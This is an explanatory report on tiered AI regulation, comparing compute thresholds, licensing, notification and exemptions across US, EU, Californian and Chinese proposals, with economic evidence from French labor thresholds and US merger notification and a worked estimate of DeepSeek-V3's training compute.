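# Tiered AI regulation: exemptions below a threshold, licensing above it

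## What is a tiered regime, and when does it amount to licensing?

Tiered AI regulation is law that treats AI systems differently depending on whether they fall above or below a threshold. Developers below the threshold have few or no extra duties. Depending on the regime, those above it must publish a safety plan, report to a government office, undergo an outside audit or, in the strictest versions, apply for permission that an official may refuse. Most proposals since 2023 have aimed at frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, which only a small number of companies can afford to build.

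Commentators often use "licensing" loosely to mean any tiered regime. The Washington think tank CSIS notes in *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of frontier AI rules, that OpenAI openly advocated licensing powerful models in 2023. Strictly, though, a license is official permission without which an activity is unlawful. Most of the laws that people cite as examples instead attach duties to an activity that is lawful without permission.

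### The parts of a tiered regime

Any such regime has four parts: the thing regulated, the quantity measured, the line itself, and the treatment on each side of it.

Lawmakers can regulate a model, a product or use, a company, or a chip. The choice matters because one model can be used in many products. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface and web access, as an example of a system. A rule about models applies to the developer before anyone knows all the uses. A rule about uses can cover a small model in a hospital but not a very large one in a video game. Rules about chips apply to the companies that sell or ship them.

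A tiered regime may base its threshold on the computing used in training, the developer's revenue, or a score on a test of dangerous skills. Others use an official list instead of a number. The rules below the threshold need as close a reading as those above it, because "below the threshold" can mean exempt from every duty or just given a shorter form to fill in.

### FLOP, training compute, post-training and inference

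Most AI thresholds are set in FLOP. One FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Total FLOP measures how much computation a job took, while FLOP/s measures how fast a machine computes. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens the total to the distance a car has traveled, which makes FLOP/s the car's speed. Specialists still confuse the two. CSIS, for example, expands FLOPs as operations "per second" while describing thresholds that count a total.

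A data center with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second would take about twelve days to reach 10^26 FLOP at full speed, and about five weeks at a third of that speed. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to the summary in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

Training compute is the total FLOP that a developer uses to train a model. In pre-training, the first stage, the model learns general patterns from an enormous body of text, images or sound. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Post-training is further training of that model. It includes fine-tuning, which uses a narrower set of examples, and reinforcement learning, in which developers reward good outputs and penalize bad ones. Inference is running the trained model to get an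 answer or have it carry out a task.

There is no agreed standard for which of these stages count. Published estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, whereas the EU AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^24 FLOP on the final pre-training run and another 3 × 10^24 on fine-tuning and data generation. The EU total is 1.1 × 10^25, just above the Act's threshold of 10^25, but counting only pre-training would put the model a fifth below it. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have given fine-tuning its own threshold. A covered model fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have become a separate covered model.

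Compute thresholds mostly exclude inference. A single request takes far less computing than a training run, although a service with hundreds of millions of users can use more computing for inference over its life than its developer used for training. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviewed the EU Act's threshold, the 2023 US reporting order and the UK's non-statutory approach, and found that none of them attaches a duty to inference.

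### The ladder of treatments

The rules above the threshold can be mild or severe. The table ranks the options by how much the state restricts what a developer can do.

| Treatment | What the developer must do | If officials do nothing | Who must act first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Post a safety plan or test results for anyone to read | The activity goes ahead | The developer |
| Notification | Tell a government office about a model, a training run or an accident | The activity goes ahead | The developer |
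| Audit | Let an outside examiner check its conduct | The activity goes ahead | The developer, by engaging the examiner |
| Self-certified conformity | Check the product against legal requirements and sign a declaration before selling it | The activity goes ahead once the developer has signed | The developer |
| Blocking power | Stop if an order arrives | The activity goes ahead | The regulator, by issuing the order |
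| License | Apply, and wait for a decision | The activity stays unlawful | The developer, by applying; then the regulator, by granting |
| Prohibition | Refrain | The activity stays unlawful | The lawmaker, by changing the rule |

The ranking does not track cost, since a yearly outside audit may well be more expensive than a declaration that a company writes about itself. Lawmakers can also combine treatments. Notification and blocking power often appear together, because officials cannot block a model they have not been told about.

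A tiered regime amounts to licensing when a developer can't release a model above the threshold until the regulator approves it. If the regulator only has the power to block models, the developer can release one unless the regulator acts. This difference remains even if both regimes use the same officials, tests and grounds for refusal. Under a blocking power, the regulator has to find the problem in time, assemble the evidence and issue an order that the developer can contest, so delay favors release. Under a license, the developer has to produce the evidence and delay keeps the model off the market, so an understaffed office can hold up an industry as effectively as a hostile one. Much of the argument over licensing is about whether it is worse to let a harmful model out or to hold back a safe one.

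Whether a law amounts to licensing depends less on its label than on whether a company must file before launch and whether the office has discretion to reject the filing. If the office can refuse a filing and the company cannot launch without one, the filing requirement is in effect a licensing requirement. Conventus Law makes a similar point about Chinese rules for companion chatbots, under which a global company may face a filing requirement "comparable in practical effect to a licensing obligation". Conversely, a law may require a permit but treat it as granted once a deadline passes, which gives the office only a limited time to block the launch.

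### Exemptions, presumptions and license exceptions

Three legal devices can free a company from the treatment above a line, and discussions of "exemptions" tend to run them together.

A categorical exemption covers everything in a defined class. A company doesn't have to apply for it, no one decides individual cases, and the exemption lasts as long as the company stays in the class. A developer whose model falls below a compute threshold usually has this kind of exemption.

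With a rebuttable presumption, the law classifies a model automatically, and the developer must prove the classification wrong to change it. The EU AI Act presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and the resulting duties apply unless the provider rebuts that presumption. Models below the threshold aren't guaranteed an exemption, because EU authorities can designate them directly, as CSIS notes.

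In export law, the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, defines a license exception in *License Exceptions* as an authorization to export, "under stated conditions", items that would otherwise require a license. The item remains controlled, and an exporter who misses a condition has no authorization. The eCFR's *Restrictions on all License Exceptions* also bars anyone from using an exception that the government has suspended or revoked. A company relying on an exception therefore has to keep checking that it is eligible, which a company under a categorical exemption mostly does not have to do.

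### A reporting line: Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) on October 30, 2023, setting the first compute threshold to take effect anywhere. The order shows how much a government can ask for without requiring a license.

The order targeted "dual-use foundation models", which it defined mainly by capability. Such a model is broadly trained, has at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. Nobody can tell in advance whether a model will have such capabilities, so the order used the amount of computation in training as a proxy. Until the Secretary of Commerce set better technical conditions, the reporting duties covered any model trained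 with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

Companies above the line had to give the government ongoing reports on their current and planned training activities, including how they protected them against theft or tampering. The reports also had to cover who held the model's weights (its learned parameters) and how securely, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Separately, anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second had to report its location and total computing power. The order also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers training large models.

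These provisions did not require approval. A company could report a planned training run and start it the same day, and the provisions gave Commerce no power to refuse. The order therefore sits at notification on the ladder. President Trump revoked it through Executive Order 14148 on January 20, 2025, as the White House reported to Congress in *House Document 119-28* (2025).

His administration later set its own threshold. Under *Executive Order 14409*, published in the Federal Register (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide when a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers of such models may choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release them to other trusted partners. Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement.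 The 2026 threshold arguably measures the danger more directly than 10^26 FLOP did, but developers whose models cross it are only invited to give access, because a government decides where to set a threshold separately from what to require above it.

### A permit list: the Chinese scholars' draft

*Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) contains an unusually clear example of a real license. A research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences released the draft in August 2023, and Stanford's DigiChina project published it in English. It has no official standing.

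It draws the line with a "negative list" of AI products and services. A national AI office would write and update the list, weighing how important each kind of AI is to the economy and society and how much harm could follow if someone attacked, tampered with or stole it. Under Article 24, nobody may develop or provide anything on the list without a permit. The requirement therefore applies from the research stage, well before release.

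Applicants would have to be legal entities established in China, with a Chinese citizen in charge, and show that they have qualified safety staff, an emergency plan and technical controls. The office would check the paperwork within 10 working days and decide within 45 days of accepting the application. It could extend the decision deadline once, by 10 days, and would have to give written reasons for a refusal. The draft contains no rule that a missed deadline counts as consent. Developers would also have to reapply when technical improvements or new uses change the risk, which is awkward for those who update their models often. Working without a permit could cost up to 4% of the previous year's revenue.

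Providers of AI that is not on the list would still have to file their details, the types of algorithm they use and a safety self-assessment within 10 working days of launch. If the file is complete, the authority registers it. This is notification, because providers file after launch and the authority has no stated discretion to reject a complete file. The draft covers almost the whole ladder, since it would also require providers to audit their products at least every two years and foundation model developers to publish a yearly social responsibility report, and would let the national office order a suspension when it believes an activity may cause harm.

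The scheme's strictness depends on a list that nobody has written. In *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law*, a specialist forum on the draft, Jason Zhou observed that the balance between innovation and safety would depend on exactly what the list included. Mingli Shi warned that a long or vague list could still hold the technology back. With a short list, nearly everyone would only have to register.

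According to its description, *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, June 2025) still includes a licensing and registry regime based on a negative list. China itself had no national law dedicated to AI as of early November 2026, when the government announced that it would speed up work on comprehensive legislation, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026).

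### Where each regime sits

In the table below, "approval" means a favorable official decision that a company must have in hand before it acts.

| Regime | Status | Treatment above the line | Approval needed first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | Revoked January 2025 | Notification | No |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Issued June 2026 | Voluntary early access, below the lowest rung | No |
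| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | In force | Notification and safety duties, with power to restrict a model later | No |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed 2024 | Audit, plus the ability to shut a model down | No |
| California SB 53 | Signed 2025 | Publication and incident reports | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed 2025 | Publication and incident reports | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Approved 2026 | Publication and mandatory outside evaluation | No |
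| US export controls on AI chips | In force | License, with conditional exceptions | Yes, unless an exception applies |
| US federal bills of 2025 and 2026 | Proposed | Varies, up to federal approval | Depends on the bill |
| Bans on superintelligence | Proposed | Prohibition | No approval available while the ban stands |
| Chinese scholars' model law | Unofficial draft | License for listed AI, notification for the rest | Yes for listed AI only |

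## Why exempt small systems, and where should the line go?

The economic case for exempting small projects rests on a mismatch between what review costs and what it achieves. Much of the cost is fixed, because someone has to write the application, run the tests and read the results whether the project is large or small. The harm that review prevents usually rises with size. Below some size, then, a review costs more than the harm it averts, and a government does better to let the project go ahead unexamined. (For AI this assumes that size, in training compute or some other unit, tracks harm reasonably well.)

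The argument for size-based exemptions is much older than AI regulation, and most of the evidence comes from fields such as labor law and merger control, where governments have set size thresholds for decades. Bradford's *Does Size Matter* reviewed the literature on regulatory costs and found economies of scale in compliance, particularly where rules impose fixed costs.

### A worked example

Suppose a country has 1,000 AI projects, of which 900 are small, 90 medium and 10 large. Reviewing each one costs $5 million. Review prevents expected harm (the cost of each possible harm multiplied by its probability) of $0.01 million per small project, $2 million per medium project and $500 million per large one. These figures are invented. The last column shows what happens if review prevents $10 million of expected harm per medium project instead.

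| Who needs a license | Projects reviewed | Cost of review | Harm prevented | Net benefit | Net benefit with medium at $10m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Large only | 10 | $50m | $5,000m | $4,950m | $4,950m |
| Medium and large | 100 | $500m | $5,180m | $4,680m | $5,400m |
| Everyone | 1,000 | $5,000m | $5,189m | $189m | $909m |

No licensing and universal licensing are the two extremes of where the line can go. Universal licensing prevents the most harm, but with the original figures it is barely better than no licensing, because the 900 reviews of small projects cost $4.5 billion and prevent only $9 million in harm. The net benefit would fall below zero if the extra caseload led reviewers to miss 4% of the harm they would otherwise have prevented at the ten large projects.

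With the original figures, the best line covers only large projects. If the medium figure is $10 million, the line should drop to include medium projects, even though the large and small ones haven't changed. A class of projects should be reviewed when the harm averted exceeds the cost of review, so medium projects belong above the line if their figure exceeds $5 million. The cost of review matters just as much. If officials could adequately review a small project for $5,000, even small projects would be worth reviewing, since each review would avert $10,000 of harm.

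### Two models of the best line

Brock and Evans (1985), in *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering*, formally modeled lighter rules for smaller firms. In their model, regulators use taxes to reduce harm to outsiders, and collecting those taxes imposes administrative costs on both the firm and the agency. Firms differ because some have more of a scarce resource, such as managerial ability. They show that when compliance has economies of scale, tiered rules may be Pareto-superior to uniform ones under certain circumstances, meaning some people gain and nobody loses.

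The weak point in Brock and Evans's analysis is the assumption, noted by Kaplow (2017) in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, that the government can observe each firm's type. A regulator who knew that much could more or less dictate efficient behavior. In Kaplow's own model, published as a journal article in 2019, the government can observe only a firm's output, which the firm can change.

Kaplow assumes that every unit of output harms outsiders and that regulation reduces this harm without eliminating it. A regulated firm pays a fixed compliance cost plus an extra cost on each unit, and the law exempts any firm whose output does not exceed a threshold. The most productive firms stay above the threshold and comply, while the least productive would have been below it anyway. Firms in between cut their output to exactly the threshold, because complying would cost them more than the profit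 they give up.

Raising the line a little has two effects on welfare. If the best line leaves some firms above it and some below, the two effects must cancel out there. In simplified notation:

(R × Q − H × L) × n + Σ(p − m − H) = 0

L is the line, H is the harm per unit from an exempt firm, and R is the lower harm per unit from a regulated one. Q is the output of a regulated firm that is indifferent between complying and shrinking to the line, and n is the number of such firms that shrink each time the line rises by one unit. The sum runs over the firms already at the line. Each now makes one more unit, which sells at price p and costs m to produce.

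The first term may be positive or negative, because a firm that shrinks to escape regulation produces less but may do more harm per unit. Suppose a regulated firm makes 100 units at $2 of harm each, or $200 in total, then cuts output to the exemption threshold of 50 units. If exempt output does $3 of harm per unit, total harm falls to $150. At $5 per unit, it rises to $250.

Compliance costs do not appear in the formula. The marginal firm is indifferent between complying and shrinking to qualify for the exemption, so what it would save on compliance equals the profit it would give up. Compliance costs still matter indirectly, by changing which firm is on the margin and how much it produces, but Kaplow finds that higher costs need not favor a higher line. If exempt output is harmful enough, the best line is zero, meaning no exemption, however expensive compliance is, because an exemption would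 attract firms that could not have afforded to comply.

Kaplow also shows that a threshold can be beneficial even when no firm is above it, because it can act as a cap on size. If every AI developer stayed under a licensing threshold, it might appear to have no effect and still be limiting the size of their models.

In the worked example, the lower line becomes the better choice if even one large project avoids licensing on paper alone. Suppose the law licenses only large projects, and one of the ten gets itself classified as medium without becoming any safer. The country saves $5 million on review but loses $500 million of protection, so the net benefit falls from $4,950 million to $4,455 million, which is less than the $4,680 million from the lower line. If the project had really shrunk to medium size and medium risk, most of the danger would have gone too, and the main loss would be whatever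 the larger project was worth.

### French firms at 50 employees

French firms have avoided growing past a size threshold in labor law. In the period economists have studied most closely, a firm that reached 50 employees had to set up a works council with its own budget, a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan, among other duties. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied tax filings for all French firms from 1995 to 2007 and based their main estimates on about 200,000 manufacturers. Normally, the number of firms falls smoothly as firm size increases. In the French data, it spiked at 49 employees, dropped sharply at 50 and stayed lower than expected at every larger size.

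They estimated from the shape of that break that the duties cost firms above the line as much as a 2.3% tax on labor would. Firms that would otherwise have had 50 to 58 workers stopped at 49. Of the firms with 49 employees, 12% had exactly 49 again the next year, while 4% of firms with 47 stayed at 47. The estimated overall welfare loss was 3.4% of GDP given how slowly French wages adjust, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely.

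These totals include much more than the cost of having a sharp line. In the flexible-wage case, nearly all of the 1.3% is the cost of complying, and only 0.02% of GDP is output lost because firms are the wrong size. The higher figure arises mainly from unemployment. The estimates also suggest that compliance costs are mostly variable rather than fixed. Garicano and colleagues found that the burden grew with each worker, and that reaching 50 employees cost a firm only about a fifth of one worker's wage.

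A more serious problem with the data is that employers reported the headcounts themselves. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, rebuilt the same measure from payroll records, which are much harder for employers to manipulate, and the spike disappeared. The share of firms declaring fewer workers than their payroll showed jumped from about 50% to 70% at the threshold, apparently because many firms had grown past it and kept reporting 49. A wrong headcount on the tax form carried no tax penalty, and under-reporting seems to have helped firms avoid obligations that applied above the threshold. The share of firms with a works council rose from around 25% to 60% where the declared headcount passed 49.

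Garicano and colleagues had considered misreporting and doubted that it could explain much, citing heavy fines and 2,190 state inspectors. They also got similar estimates from payroll-based data, because their method relies more on the shortage of firms well above the line than on the spike. That is a fair defense of the 2.3%, but not of the welfare figures. If a good share of firms above 50 employees never took on the duties, a model in which they all did will overstate the cost to the economy.

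The French dispute suggests checking who measures AI systems against a threshold. Developers usually calculate their own training compute, and without an agreed standard for what to include, a developer near the threshold may find it easier to stay below it by changing the calculation than by changing the model.

### US mergers after 2001

A threshold can also change what companies do well below it. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, US companies planning a merger above a certain size must notify the antitrust agencies and then wait, usually up to 30 days, before closing the deal. The agencies can go to court to stop it, so on the ladder of treatments this is notification backed by blocking power. A 2001 amendment raised the main threshold from roughly $10–15 million to $50 million. It didn't change which mergers were illegal, so a harmful $30 million deal was still unlawful, but the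 companies no longer had to report it.

In *Stealth Consolidation*, Wollmann (2019) used the change as a natural experiment, comparing newly exempt deals with larger deals that still needed notification, before and after 2001. Within each group he also compared mergers between competitors with other mergers, since a general boom in deals should lift both kinds. Notifications fell by 70% and investigations of newly exempt deals by about 90%, according to figures he repeats in a later paper, *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*. Mergers between competitors rose sharply among the newly exempt deals but not among those that still needed notification.

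Wollmann (2018), *Online Appendix to “Stealth Consolidation”*, estimates the increase at about 324 mergers a year. Over ten years, these extra mergers consolidated more than $50 billion of US output, according to the American Economic Association's *Stealth consolidation under weakened antitrust laws* (2019). The agencies had blocked only a few mergers a year before the change, so most of the benefit of notification must have come from deterring companies from attempting deals. Judging a licensing office by its refusals would miss this kind of deterrence.

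More mergers between competitors do not necessarily mean less competition, and Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, objected that the study had not shown the harm. Later work supplies much of the missing evidence. Wollmann studied about 4,000 changes of ownership at US dialysis clinics between 1996 and 2017. Companies had to report only about half of them. He reports in *How to Get Away with Merger* (Microeconomic Insights) that exemption cut the likelihood of enforcement by about 90%. After exempt deals that sharply reduced local competition, patients' survival rates fell by 2 percentage points from a base of 86%. He estimates that reporting every deal would have produced about $2.1 billion in benefits for $10 million in agency costs, excluding the companies' filing costs.

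Dialysis is close to a worst case for exempting acquisitions by dollar value, because the market is so small that a clinic worth a few million dollars can be a patient's only alternative to the buyer's. Whether AI has similar cases, such as a modest model specialized in something dangerous, depends on what the threshold measures.

Companies also kept mergers below the reporting threshold when they could. *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes* (Aggarwal and Baxamusa, 2024) describes earlier research by Kepler, Naiker and Stewart that found deals for private companies bunching just below the threshold. Aggarwal and Baxamusa found no bunching in their own data on publicly traded targets, whose market value is easy to check. But they found that companies cut research spending and patenting more after unreported deals than after reported ones of similar size. So a measure that companies can't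 easily manipulate stops them from gaming the threshold, but it doesn't address harmful activity that was already below it.

The Act already forbade companies to manipulate a deal's value to escape notification, as Wollmann's appendix notes, but they could still choose not to publish the value. After 2001, the number of deals with undisclosed values grew by nearly 50% relative to deals with published values, which Wollmann attributes at least partly to a wish to avoid antitrust attention.

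### The sharp edge

Any numerical threshold treats some nearly identical systems differently. The EU AI Act's presumption of systemic risk applies to a model 1% above the compute threshold but not to one 1% below it, although nobody thinks danger jumps at that point. Such thresholds are arbitrary, as critics say, but it doesn't follow that they are bad policy.

If the line is in the right place, society loses almost nothing by reviewing a project slightly below it or exempting one slightly above, because a review at the line prevents harm worth just what it costs. But if developers pay for the review, they have an incentive to stay below the line. In the worked example, one extra unit of size can bring a $5 million bill, and any developer that values its growth past the line at less than that will stop short. Economists call such a jump in the total bill a notch.

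The usual response is to phase the duties in, either over time or by size. France tried phasing them in over time. *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022) describes the rules that applied for most of the period from 2002 to 2015. A firm had to exceed the threshold for 12 months out of three years, and then had another year to comply. This spared firms that crossed the threshold only briefly, but the spike in declared headcounts appeared anyway. The more elaborate test may have made the problem worse, because neither workers nor outside unions had the information to work out a firm's legal headcount. A 2019 law softened the thresholds further.

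Phasing in duties by size replaces one large step with several small ones. Portugal's labor law has many thresholds, and Garicano and colleagues note that Portuguese firm sizes show no clear spike like the one in France. But Braguinsky, Branstetter and Regateiro, whose study of Portugal is cited by both Garicano and colleagues and Kaplow, still found substantial effects on firm size and productivity. They describe a gradual build-up of individually small costs that together discourage growth. Phasing in removes the most visible distortion and perhaps the strongest sense of unfairness, but firms still have to pay for the duties.

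Reporting and audit requirements are also easier to increase gradually with size than licensing is. A government can ask for a short report at one size, a longer one at the next and an audit above that, but a developer either has a license or doesn't. The government can still require a cheap filing below the licensing line and use the filings to decide who needs a full review.

In the first version of the example, suppose that all the preventable harm from the 90 medium projects comes from nine of them, at $20 million each, and that a filing costing $100,000 per project is enough to identify those nine. Filings from all 90 cost $9 million, full reviews of the nine cost $45 million, and together they avert $180 million in harm. Combined with the large-project reviews, this raises the net benefit to $5,076 million, more than any single threshold achieves with the same figures. The gain depends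 on the filing identifying the right nine projects, which would be hard to do with a form.

Officials could instead grant exemptions case by case. Earnhart, Jacobson and colleagues show in *Discretionary Exemptions from Environmental Regulation* that this can improve welfare when a rule is otherwise inflexible, but their result assumes a fully informed and benevolent regulator. A regulator with less information or worse motives may do better with an arbitrary threshold published in advance.

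### When harm is rare and extreme

Researchers can learn from thousands of French payrolls and American mergers, but no comparable record exists for the harms that most worry supporters of AI licensing, such as an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over an advanced system. The cost-benefit rule still applies in principle, since it requires only expected harm, but expected harm is hard to estimate without such a record.

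Suppose the worst outcome of a project would cost $50 billion. A $5 million review then pays for itself if it lowers the probability of that outcome by at least 1 in 10,000. The $2 million figure for a medium project corresponds to a reduction of 1 in 25,000, and the $10 million figure to 1 in 5,000. The two figures put the line in different places, but a country with 90 medium projects would almost certainly see no disaster in either case, so officials could not learn from experience which figure was right until long after they had to choose.

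Uncertainty about how dangerous projects are is also a reason to lower the threshold. Suppose officials estimate that licensing averts $2 million in expected harm per medium project, but allow a 1% chance that these projects are as dangerous as large ones. The expected harm averted rises to about $7 million per project, so medium projects should need a license. By this calculation, licensing medium projects becomes worthwhile once that chance exceeds only about 0.6%. For small projects the cutoff is about 1%, above which it is worthwhile to license all 1,000 projects.

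That result is as much a reason for caution about the arithmetic as about high thresholds. Licensing everything on a 1-in-100 suspicion would mean licensing almost any technology that could conceivably cause a catastrophe. The arithmetic also assumes that reviewers would recognize the danger. If they caught only one in ten of the dangerous small projects, the break-even probability would rise from about 1% to about 10%. And the $5 million leaves out what the public loses when a license delays or deters a useful project. If that loss were $1 million per small project, universal licensing would cost another $900 million.

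Kaplow's model points toward a low threshold, and possibly no exemption at all, when exempt activity is very harmful. But he assumes a known, constant harm per unit of output, and nobody can give that figure for a danger that may appear suddenly at some unknown level of capability. One of his side remarks probably applies more directly. Fines and lawsuits deter small firms less because they often cannot pay, so the firms that regulators most often exempt can be the ones that after-the-fact penalties control least. No startup could pay for a $50 billion disaster, and few large companies could either.

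The findings on behavior apply better to AI, at least in direction. Developers will have the same reasons as French employers to keep a reported number low, and exempt activity may grow as exempt mergers did after 2001. But estimates from 200,000 manufacturers are a poor guide to the size of the effect among a handful of frontier laboratories, where one company's decision could matter more than the average. Congress could also reverse the 2001 change to the merger threshold if it came to regret it, whereas an irreversible disaster would leave no chance to correct an AI threshold. This strengthens the case for cheap notification well below any licensing line. The merger comparison makes that option look somewhat better than it is, though, because antitrust officials who receive a filing already know roughly what a harmful merger looks like.

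## What should the threshold measure?

Exempting small AI systems makes sense only if they are mostly harmless. Nobody can measure a model's harm before it exists, so lawmakers have to measure something else. The main candidates are training compute, the model's results on tests of dangerous skills, the developer's spending on AI, its revenue, the number of users and the type of use.

An ideal measure would closely track how dangerous a model is. Developers would know its value before training, while they could still take precautions, and outsiders could check it. Developers also couldn't lower it without making the model safer. No candidate measure meets all four conditions.

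| Measure | Available before training? | Can outsiders check it? | Can a developer manipulate it? | How closely does it track danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, as an estimate | In principle, through data center records | Hard to cut without weakening the model, though counting methods vary | Moderately |
| Tested capability | No, only as a forecast | Partly, with access to the model and expert testers | Fairly easily | Fairly closely, if the tests work |
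| Development spending | Yes, from budgets | Yes, with access to company accounts | To some extent, through corporate structure | Loosely, since it identifies leading developers and not dangerous models |
| Company revenue | Yes | Yes, from audited accounts | To some extent, through corporate structure | Poorly |
| Number of users | No | Partly, but rarely for open models | Hard | Closely for failures that affect many people, poorly for misuse by a few |
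| Type of use | Sometimes | Partly | To some extent | Closely for harms tied to a setting, poorly for faults that arise in training |

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) rated eleven possible measures in what they call a first pass. The table mostly follows their ratings on compute, capability, users and use. The ratings are expert judgments.

### Users, uses and revenue

The number of users is a reasonable guide to how much damage a failure could do. The EU already uses it to regulate online platforms, which take on extra duties at 45 million monthly users. But a developer can't count users until after release, and someone could steal and misuse a model before it has any. If the developer publishes the weights, it may never learn how many people use the model. A handful of users with a dangerous purpose would also barely change the count.

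Type of use works well where harm depends on the setting, as with bias in hiring or school admissions. Heim and Koessler think most AI rules shouldn't depend on compute, partly for this reason. But general-purpose models have more uses than legislators can foresee, and a user usually can't detect or fix a fault that arose in training. Rules about use can also cover unexpected cases. HB 1709, a Texas bill, covered AI decisions with a material effect on access to jobs and services. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that an employer who advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment under the bill, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

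Revenue is easy to check but is a poor measure of danger, because a well-funded laboratory can build a powerful model before it sells anything. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) advise against generic measures of company size because they can miss influential AI developers and cover large companies from other industries that are only trying out the technology. Revenue better indicates which companies can afford to comply, and California's SB 53 uses it for roughly that purpose, alongside a compute threshold.

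The California report, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, sorts thresholds into four groups according to whether they measure the developer, the cost of the model, the model itself or its impact. Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting with the purpose of the law. A law meant to protect startups could use headcount or revenue, while one meant to prevent misuse of a dangerous skill could use tests of that skill. They recommend that lawmakers then ask when the figure will be available, whether experts agree on how to measure it and whether outsiders can check it.

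### Training compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler's case for measuring compute begins with scaling laws, the observed tendency of a model's loss, or prediction error, to fall as training compute rises. Lower loss usually goes with greater capability, and a more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or if it fails after many people have come to rely on it. All three relationships are imprecise, and Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk.

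They defend using compute on practical grounds. A developer planning a training run that will cost millions of dollars has to estimate the compute in advance anyway. A cloud company can see how much computing a customer uses without seeing the customer's data or model design. Compute is also hard to game because, with a given design and training method, using less of it produces a worse model, whereas a developer might lower a test score without reducing the model's underlying ability. And since compute costs money, a high threshold spares startups and universities.

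They conclude from this that cruder measures should trigger duties that are less burdensome and easier to reverse. A developer that crosses a compute threshold should have to notify the government, test its model and assess the risks, and the results should determine which safeguards the model needs. Heim and Koessler would allow some precautions on the basis of compute alone, such as protecting the weights against theft, provided the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary.

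Bommasani and colleagues also conclude that lawmakers shouldn't use compute alone and that it may work best as an initial filter. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reaches the same conclusion and notes that developers' own safety frameworks most often use capability thresholds. Opinions differ more on how much the flaws of compute matter. When Bommasani and colleagues invited comments on a draft, some respondents called compute thresholds necessary and others wanted a firmer rejection, though all acknowledged significant flaws.

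So far, outsiders can check compute more in theory than in practice. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), none of the EU, US and UK regimes has set up an independent technical way to verify the figures that developers report. Bommasani and colleagues warn that companies may not comply with a law if they decide for themselves whether it covers them. Few appeared to comply with earlier AI rules in New York that left this decision to them.

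Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, has used capability as a proxy for compute. To find models above 10^25 FLOP whose developers had not disclosed their compute, it looked for test scores at least as high as those of the weaker models known to be above that line. This is a sensible way to build a database, but a regulator who did the same would lose the main advantage of compute, which is that it doesn't depend on test scores.

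### Estimating the compute behind DeepSeek-V3

Anyone who knows the size of a standard language model and how much text it trained on can estimate its training compute:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six per parameter for each token. The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act (2025) give this formula for some "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token.

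DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is not dense. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it has 671 billion parameters but activates only 37 billion of them for each token, and its main training run used 14.8 trillion tokens. The inactive parameters add almost no computation, so the estimate should leave them out:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

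Someone who mistakenly used all 671 billion parameters would get 6.0 × 10^25, about 18 times the correct figure, and would wrongly conclude that the model exceeds the EU's threshold.

The lowest of the three thresholds below, 10^24, comes from a treaty proposal. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists it as the strictest of four proposed limits on total training compute, the highest of which is 10^27.

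| Line | Where it appears | DeepSeek-V3 at 3.3 × 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | A proposed treaty ban | Above it, by a factor of 3.3 |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act, presumption of systemic risk | Below it, at about a third of the line |
| 10^26 | US Executive Order 14110, now revoked | Below it, at about a thirtieth of the line |

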